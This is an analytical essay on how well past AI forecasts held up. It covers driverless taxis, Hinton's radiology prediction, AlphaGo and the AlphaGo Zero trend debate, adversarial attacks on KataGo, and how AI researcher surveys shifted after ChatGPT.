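Waymo was running driverless services in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The most detailed figures are for California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Waymo provided 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars had 6 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting any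 contact, however slight, which was the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures.

Waymo still depends on remote staff and on Alphabet, Google's parent company. Remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. Nearly half the miles that quarter were driven without a passenger, and by the end of July Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), though other ventures account for part of that loss. Waymo has shown that driverless taxis can work in many cities, but not yet that they can cover their costs.

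### The advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, had better grounds for confidence than most forecasters, because neural networks had become good at classifying photographs and reading a medical scan looked like a similar task. In 2012 he and two students entered a network called AlexNet in a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best network's error rate was 3.6%, below the roughly 5% of a practised human.

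At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, shared the stage and did not object.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which required far more precise timing. An American who starts medical school needs at least nine years to qualify as a radiologist. Students who took the advice in 2016 would otherwise have started work as radiologists in about 2025, and if AI wasn't ready by then, patients would wait longer for their results. Some students seem to have avoided the field. US medical graduates filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, according to The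 Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, which attributes this to fear of AI. By 2024 the number choosing radiology had nearly doubled.

The profession grew in the meantime. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the number of US radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years, that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and that average pay reached $571,000. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

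Hinton was much more accurate about the technology. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of them are for radiology. Some of these tools only sort urgent cases or draft reports, but others read particular kinds of image at least as well as specialists. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

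### Why better reading did not replace the reader

A program can beat radiologists on average and still miss things they would catch. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of a program that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would overlook only 0.5%. The real gain is smaller, because some nodules are hard for both.

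Screening for rare diseases can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a program detects 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. It will flag about 48 sick people and 498 healthy ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms are false. Someone has to check them, and human checks aren't always reliable. In one study that Knowable Magazine describes, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing incorrect AI predictions.

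Reading images is also only part of the work. Radiologists discuss treatment with patients and other doctors, decide which scan to order and perform image-guided procedures. Hinton now says he misjudged this. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a June interview, he explains that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had become a radiologist who only interpreted scans.

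His other explanation is economic. As AI makes each reading faster and cheaper, hospitals order more scans. If the number of scans rises by 25% and each takes 20% less of a radiologist's time, the total work is unchanged (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Hinton may be giving AI too much credit, because an ageing population needs more scans anyway. More scanning also creates work for radiologic technologists, the people who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size would normally have.

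### Liability and adoption

Someone has to answer for a tool's errors, even if the tool is reliable and covers the whole task. In the United States a physician normally signs the radiology report and can be sued over a missed tumour. A hospital that buys reading software therefore usually still pays a radiologist, and saves money only if the radiologist reads more scans. One exception is a program that the Food and Drug Administration authorized in 2018, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Its maker accepted liability for the program's errors.

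Waymo has an advantage in deployment because it owns the service, takes responsibility for the driving and can put new software in every car. IBM had to persuade hospitals one at a time and fit Watson into each one's records system and habits, as the MD Anderson project showed. Better software would have removed much of the delay in driverless cars, but on its own it would have done less for oncology and radiology.

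### Early or wrong?

Hinton's defence is that he was "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. A delay doesn't refute a forecast that a technology will work, and people who think it does can become too pessimistic. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek ran an article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Within four years Waymo was giving more than 50,000 rides a day in California alone. The missed dates were good evidence that the problem was harder than companies had said, but only weak evidence that it couldn't be solved.

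The same defence works less well for Watson, because IBM was selling a particular system and that system failed. Language models now answer medical questions in ordinary English, much as IBM had imagined in its advertisement, but they use a different method and owe little to Watson.

In radiology, AI has matched or outperformed specialists on some kinds of image within Hinton's outer limit of ten years, but not across the whole field. The number of radiologists has risen, although his prediction implied that it would fall. It may still fall one day, but Hinton told his interviewer that he did not know whether it would.

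Critics have since used the error against Hinton's other views. A clip from the June interview spread online in September 2026, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) cited it as a reason to distrust calls to regulate AI. The same month, according to the Chinese news report *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, mentioned the radiology forecast alongside Hinton's suggestion that AI might have a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Huang, whose company profits from AI's growth, also objected that no rigorous model supports the 10%. His objection is fair, and Hinton, who became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023, concedes that nobody knows how to make a good estimate. The radiology forecast is weaker evidence against the 10%, because Hinton was wrong mainly about hospitals and the demand for scans, and came closer on what the machines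 would be able to do.

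## AlphaGo in 2016

The best-known forecasts for the board game Go were too late, whereas forecasts for driverless cars and AI radiology were too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat a top professional on equal terms, though he said he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the same year that programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world.

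Some experts had expected superhuman Go to take less than another decade. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most, according to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted 2015. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question, so the common claim that experts expected another decade rests on the predictions of a few individuals.

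### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo played its first professional opponent, Fan Hui, a three-time European champion. It won all five formal games, although Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move. DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that a program would beat a professional then jumped from 30% to 90%. It stopped there only because people disagreed about whether the match counted.

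Lee was much stronger than Fan and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. But on the eve of the match, forecasts on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 64% and 65%. Brundage also thought AlphaGo had a very good chance. DeepMind had published ratings for versions of the program running on different numbers of graphics chips, with two seconds to think per move. Brundage extrapolated the trend in these ratings to the equivalent of about five minutes per move, which was closer to match conditions, and found that AlphaGo would reach roughly Lee's level without any improvement to the software.

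AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, losing the fourth game after some strange and plainly bad moves. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which beat the Ke Jie version in 89 games out of 100. The match against Lee drew the largest audience, but people who had followed the January news and agreed with the forecasting sites already gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, so they had little reason to change their minds in March.

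### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and no simple count of pieces shows who is ahead. AlphaGo handled these two difficulties with two neural networks. The *policy network* estimated which moves in a position were worth considering. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in 30 million positions from strong players' games, then improved it by having it play against itself. The *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a position. Monte Carlo tree search combined the two by exploring many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the policy network favoured and that had led to good positions so far. Even without look-ahead, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs.

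### Was it a break in the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned about advanced AI for years, wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) calls AlphaGo a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs.

Brundage thought much of the jump came from hardware. Go programs have Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four and an 800-point lead means winning 99 in 100. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested ran on 48 processors and one graphics chip and had a rating of about 2,200, only slightly above the programs Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips and rated well over 3,000. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, while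 one or two people worked on Facebook's Go program, which had just climbed two or three ranks in a few months.

The longer record also looks gradual. Before AlphaGo, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that software tended to improve incrementally, along fairly smooth curves over several years. Grace's later page for the research group AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), estimates that AI took more than 30 years to progress from human beginner to superhuman play, which it reached in 2017.

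In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance fairly smoothly, compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend in Go programs. Programs had gained about one *stone* a year since 1980. A stone is the head start that offsets a difference of one amateur rank. He estimated that the version that beat Fan was four or five stones better than the best program of 2012, and that one of those stones came from extra computing power. This was close to the trend. But AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 program. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five.

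| Baseline | What it implied | How early AlphaGo was |
|---|---|---|
| Coulom's guess in 2014 | A win in about 2024 | About 8 years |
| Yamashita's extrapolation in 2011 | Superhuman play in 2015 | One year late |
| One stone a year, applied to the version that beat Fan | About 4 stones since 2012 | Roughly on time |
| 200 Elo points a year, applied to AlphaGo Zero | About 1,000 points since 2012, against an actual 3,200 | 11 years, before adjustments |

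Christiano took some years off the last figure to account for hardware and for the way ratings based on a program's games against itself exaggerate differences at the top. He still guessed in the end that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years early. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the curve look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014.

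The trend did break, but mostly after the result that led people to say it had. The 2015 program was roughly as strong as an observer who allowed for hardware should have expected, and the 2017 program was far stronger than that. The break is weaker evidence about AGI than about Go, because hardly anyone had been investing in Go before DeepMind did. Companies already compete hard to build commercially valuable AI, so it is harder for one of them to leap ahead just by making a serious effort.

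### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected one project to find a key insight and quickly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected slower progress spread across many firms, because he thought competence came mainly from accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts, which firms would trade.

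In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), Yudkowsky argued during the Lee Sedol match that events had followed his model, because one company with a big insight had overtaken everyone without buying parts from other Go developers. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* (2016) that this is normal for a single product. He argued that a small team can sometimes make a large gain on a narrow task, but an AGI would need competence across nearly everything an economy does. Whole economies improve steadily, he said, because thousands of small gains average out. He asked for a dataset showing that some class of AI software had larger and more general jumps than other software.

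AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a better argument. It used one network instead of two, trained on no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and the program had improved. As he read Hanson, that sort of knowledge should have prevented rapid gains. He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

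Hanson answered that computer science had always produced simple tools with superhuman performance on particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. He thought broad systems still needed complicated combinations of tools, and that the number of general tools already found was little evidence of how many more AGI would require.

The concession about self-play matters more than Yudkowsky allowed. A Go program can generate unlimited practice games and determine with certainty who won each one, but this isn't possible when running a company or treating a patient. Someone with Hanson's view could therefore have given AlphaGo Zero a fair chance of succeeding, so the Bayes factor of its success against that view is modest. The factor is still more than 1, because Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge gave no particular reason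 to expect a program to do better without such knowledge. Neither man had published a forecast for Go that the result could test. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, yet he counted it as evidence for his side because reality had been more extreme than his position.

### "There's no fire alarm"

The same month, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay on why no such result would settle the matter. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did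 so in only three of eight groups. Each person tried to look calm while checking the others, so they all saw calm faces.

According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He argued that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but no alarm, because people could always dispute what a result meant. AlphaGo was his main example. He thought it relied on more general methods than Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and he had revised his own views in response. But nobody has data from other civilizations showing how many years pass between a Go victory and AGI. A sceptic could always say that Go had turned out to be easier than it looked, and would often be right, since the first impressive tasks that machines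 master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

Yudkowsky gave historical examples of insiders failing to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he ran one. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. One was a score of 80% to 90% on a test of common-sense pronoun puzzles, where the best result was then 50% to 60%. Within months a system reached about 70%. The essay also cites a 2016 survey of AI researchers in which rewording the question moved the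 forecast by decades.

These cases show that a confident "not for decades" is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky picked them because the experts were too pessimistic. Leon Dostert was just as confident, and wrong in the other direction, when he promised machine translation within three to five years. The essay's practical advice doesn't depend on short timelines, however. Yudkowsky argues that people who postpone safety research until AGI is clearly near are waiting for agreement that won't come.

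In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace accepts that people show less caution when others are watching, but disputes the rest of the analogy. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Societies acted on the ozone hole and the risks of genetic engineering without any single moment when concern became acceptable. Evidence built up, and a few people risked embarrassment early, which made it easier for others. One reader objected that Covid and climate change show how badly this process can go. Grace had conceded that it might not be good enough, but if she is right, each demonstration can somewhat change what people are willing to say, even if none convinces everybody.

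Others proposed choosing the warning signs beforehand. In 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist sceptical of AI risk, listed several "canaries", including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors (summarized in *New article from Oren Etzioni*). In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) offer a more systematic method, in which experts map which milestones lead to which others and pick out the ones that would signal transformative progress. Naming a result in advance, as some people later did in mathematics, at least stops them from reinterpreting it afterwards, but they may still disagree about whether it has been achieved. Driverless taxis now operate in many cities, for example, but only within limited areas, so people can still argue about whether they count as fully self-driving cars.

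The essay's claim about agreement has held up better than its claim about embarrassment. No result has produced a consensus on when AGI will arrive, but worrying about AI in public became far more respectable after ChatGPT, and some readers concluded that the alarm had gone off after all.

### Losing to a bad player

By the early 2020s, Go programs were so much stronger than people that hardly anyone disputed calling them "superhuman". Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of them. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. In the best-known version of the attack, it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The same attack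 worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned it and consistently beat the programs without computer help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions. One attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker still won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations for each move. The defence helped somewhat, since win rates fell from above 97% and the successful attacks may now be narrower. But the weakness remained, even though Go has fixed rules and the developer knew what kind of attack to expect.

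An Elo rating treats strength as a single number. On that scale, a 97% win rate would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, which is absurd for a program that plays poor Go. "Superhuman" therefore has to mean better than any person against opponents who are trying to play well, which is narrower than what it seemed to mean in 2016. During the Lee match, Yudkowsky compared spotting a mistake by AlphaGo to spotting a pattern in share prices with the naked eye. After the fourth game he revised this to "superhuman with bugs", and expected programs without the bugs within a few years. Eight years later, Go programs still had bugs that a person who knew where to look could find.

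## ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the surveys of AI researchers

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. It ran on a *language model*, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI then trained the model further, using human ratings, to give helpful answers. Unlike IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which were each built to play one game, ChatGPT could write a school essay, summarize a contract or draft computer code, and anyone with a web browser could try it. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023.

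The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and asked a larger sample almost the same questions in October 2023. No earlier demonstration had surveys before and after it that were so easy to compare. Between the two rounds, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their estimates of how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe hardly rose.

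### The rounds of the survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) began in 2016, and AI Impacts has kept most of its wording since. Some respondents answer a question about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that beat human workers at every task. Others answer a question about *full automation of labour*, meaning machines that beat human workers in every occupation. Both groups are told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what machines could do, not whether anyone would adopt them.

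| Round | Whom the team asked | Answers (response rate) | HLMI: 10% chance by | HLMI: 50% chance by | Full automation: 10% chance by | Full automation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

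These dates come from Grace and colleagues, who recalculated some of the older ones. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059 for HLMI.

The team averages respondents' probabilities rather than the years they name, because some people answer "never", which the team records as 100 million years. With those answers included, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years in Adamczewski's tables of the 2023 data. In an average of probabilities, a "never" answer counts as 0% in every year.

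The raw answers to the two questions also differ widely. When asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20 for HLMI and 70 for full automation. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their median was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for full automation within 50. People asked about occupations must first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. Thinking about hard cases may make their forecasts more cautious.

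AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. The results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, but the group has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. If "sooner" means that the expected dates moved earlier again, the 2023 shift was not just a temporary reaction that faded once chatbots became familiar.

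### How large the change was

From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, although those six years included AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie and the release of GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. Even this small shift suggests some update toward earlier HLMI. Someone who learned only that HLMI had not yet arrived should have moved the date slightly later, because they could now rule out the early years, to which they had given some probability.

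The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 26 years *later* over the same period and then 48 years earlier after ChatGPT, so more than half of the second change reversed the first. The early samples were small (97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022), and a few dozen unusual respondents could account for a good part of the swing.

The 13-year and 48-year shifts are about the same in proportion. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation, a little over a third in each case.

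Changes in a median date can also exaggerate changes in belief, because when a probability curve rises slowly, a modest change in probability moves the median by many years. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the 2023 forecast for 2047 was 50%. The odds therefore rose from about 1:2 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 2, or slightly less if the real curve ran above the straight line. That is no more than the factor in the earlier worked example, where a laboratory succeeded at a single test it had announced in advance, and it is not obviously excessive as a response to a whole year of new systems.

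The average doesn't show how many researchers changed their minds. A rise from 33% to 50% could mean that every researcher raised their estimate by 17 points, or that a third raised theirs by 50 points and the rest didn't change theirs.

The near-term forecasts moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked in both years about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a new one by a popular musician. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and on average they moved one year earlier. If a typical task had been eight years away, the expected wait fell by an eighth, compared with a third for HLMI. Researchers changed their general picture of AI more than their forecasts for particular tasks. They may have concluded that the later steps were easier than they had thought, but a change of mood would produce the same pattern.

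### Did ChatGPT cause it?

The change could have several causes, of which ChatGPT is the most obvious. Grace and colleagues list other events from the fourteen months between the rounds: the release of GPT-4, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and new government interest in regulation. The survey can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of reading that famous colleagues were worried.

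Some of the rival explanations for the 13-year shift can be tested. The move from two venues to six probably didn't cause it, as the opening section explained. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a change in where respondents came from could move the result. But even if the share of these respondents had gone from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

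Question wording has an enormous effect on the level of the forecasts, but it has that effect in every round, and the team had not changed the HLMI question. The half of the 2023 sample who got the version that produces later dates still put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the 37 years from both halves combined in 2022. For full automation, the team compared only people who received the same version of the question, and found a difference that would arise by chance about once in 200 surveys if views had not changed. A small doubt remains because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions.

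So researchers' views very probably changed. It is less clear why ChatGPT should have changed them, since people who publish at these conferences had been able to read about GPT-3 since 2020, and many had used it. ChatGPT was a better and much more convenient version of something they already knew. Either they had underestimated GPT-3, or they overreacted to ChatGPT, or most of what they learned came from GPT-4.

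Metaculus provides a partial check because its users can update their forecasts at any time. One question is about when someone will announce a general AI, defined as a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. The median answer moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Three-quarters of that change came between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT existed for only the last month of 2022, so Metaculus users had probably reacted to earlier systems that most of the public had never heard of. The comparison with the survey is loose because different people answered different questions, but it is consistent with the idea that many researchers were catching up in 2023 with evidence that was already available.

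### Estimates of the danger

ESPAI respondents also divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
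| Respondents who want society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The surveys provide little evidence that ChatGPT frightened AI researchers into caring about safety. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change in seven years. After ChatGPT, the mean fell, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The large increase in support for safety research came between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date of HLMI barely changed.

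The medians can hide small shifts, though, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance. The median answer to a separate question, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, so the survey could easily have missed a real change of three or four percentage points.

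Respondents may not have settled estimates to change. When the team asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI, the median was 10%, twice the figure for all AI-related causes. No one could consistently give both answers, but different people answered the two questions. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference might be noise, or that a more detailed story might seem more plausible. The same difference appeared in 2023 with much larger samples, which makes noise unlikely.

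When Grace (2024) summarized the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. The team had tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in the invitations. Senior researchers, those with more than 1,000 citations, were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. Of those who did, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. If worried researchers were over-represented, the true level of concern is lower than the survey suggests. This bias could hide a rise in concern after ChatGPT only if it shrank between 2022 and 2023.

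Near-term danger could have risen even though the 5% estimate held steady, because respondents were assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. Multiplying 5% by the chance of HLMI by 2047 gives about 1.7% with the 2022 forecast and 2.5% with the 2023 one. This crude calculation combines answers from different people, and it leaves out the argument that HLMI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier, because there would be less time to prepare.

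### Hinton and Bengio

The impression that AI researchers became alarmed in 2023 comes largely from a few famous scientists. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Within days he forecast 5 to 20 years instead, "but without much confidence".

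Much of Hinton's update came from a new theory of what the systems were, not just from a chatbot's performance. He had spent his career assuming that computer models would improve by becoming more like brains. By 2023 he suspected that they already had a better way of learning, because GPT-4 held far more general knowledge than any person in what he took to be far fewer connections. Identical copies of a model can also learn from different data and share the results at once, which people can't do. Someone who rejected his theory could reasonably have updated much less after seeing the same chatbot.

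Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was "decades or even centuries away" but now believed it could take a few decades or only a few years. He had told the BBC in May that he felt "lost" when faced with where his life's work might lead.

In May 2023, both men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers said they kept it short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Katja Grace made a similar point in her answer to the "fire alarm" essay, arguing that a few people who accept some embarrassment early make it easier for others to speak.

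Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, did not sign. He thought that language models lacked essential parts of intelligence and that fears of extinction were far-fetched. He had seen the same systems and knew the field equally well. The three men's disagreement shows how much an update depends on what a person already believed. Well-known converts are also a poor guide to the profession's views, because the press rarely covers scientists whose estimates haven't changed.

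### Were the experts surprised?

Whether a Bayes factor of 2 was too large depends partly on how surprising the new systems should have been. Scott Alexander compared the 2016 survey's dates for individual milestones with what AI had achieved since and judged the forecasts "just right", though he later corrected some of the scoring. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that language models had surprised most experts.

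If the experts' forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the milestones should have arrived by the dates at which experts gave them a 50% chance. It is hard to judge which have arrived, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to. A task can therefore count as feasible even if nobody has demonstrated it, and two careful scorers can disagree about many items.

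Alexander's verdict and Cotra and Piper's can also both be true. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write a history essay that would earn a high grade in secondary school by about 2026, and ChatGPT could write a respectable one in 2022. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in 2023 researchers still expected this to happen in the future. Forecasts that were too late for language and too early for robots can look excellent when averaged. The milestones are also not independent tests, because one language model can achieve several of them at once.

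For HLMI, the errors on language probably matter more than the average does. Reading, writing and programming make up a large part of office work and of AI research itself, so early success at them is evidence about many other tasks. But ESPAI's definition of HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as laundry. A researcher who changed their HLMI date a lot because of ChatGPT should have been able to explain how it would help with physical work.

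### Carlsmith on being moved by what one expected

Carlsmith published his essay on predictable updating in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, when many people were becoming more worried. He was more concerned with people who had expected something like the new models, but changed their views anyway when they saw them, than with people who were surprised. He saw the first group's reaction as a sign that they had made a mistake somewhere.

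Conservation of expected evidence limits how far an event can raise any other probability, and the limit is tighter the more the person expected the event:

P(hypothesis | event) ≤ P(hypothesis) / P(event)

Suppose that in 2021 a researcher gave an 80% chance to a fluent, general-purpose chatbot by 2023 and a 20% chance to HLMI by 2035. Even if HLMI by 2035 were impossible without such a chatbot, the chatbot's arrival could raise the HLMI estimate to no more than 25%. If the researcher tries ChatGPT and raises the HLMI estimate to 40%, at least one of these three estimates must be wrong, unless the researcher has learned something else since 2021.

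The inequality doesn't show which number is wrong. The 40% may be an overreaction to a vivid experience. Carlsmith thought the earlier estimate was often at fault, because people can accept an argument about future AI without believing, at a gut level, that its conclusion will happen to them. When a machine answers their questions in fluent English, the conclusion they had already accepted starts to feel real. Someone who can foresee this reaction should correct their estimate now instead of waiting for the machine. Carlsmith's own estimate of catastrophe by 2070 rose from 5% in 2021 to more than 10% by May 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

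Hinton's change of mind passes this test, since he had not expected such systems so soon. The ESPAI respondents are harder to judge. A researcher who knew GPT-3 well and expected steady improvement had little reason to update much in 2023. One who had paid no attention to language models could update a lot without being inconsistent, although the earlier inattention might itself be a fault.

One reply is that people expect events only in outline. Someone could have predicted a fluent chatbot and still have learned a lot from how OpenAI built it. OpenAI mainly enlarged a program that predicts text, rather than discovering how to represent meaning or common sense. Such details have their own Bayes factors. This is a fair point, but it can easily be used to excuse an overreaction, because every event has details that nobody predicted. The details should move people in both directions. GPT-4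 often understood what its users meant and declined many dangerous requests, which should have reassured people who had feared that AI would take every instruction literally.

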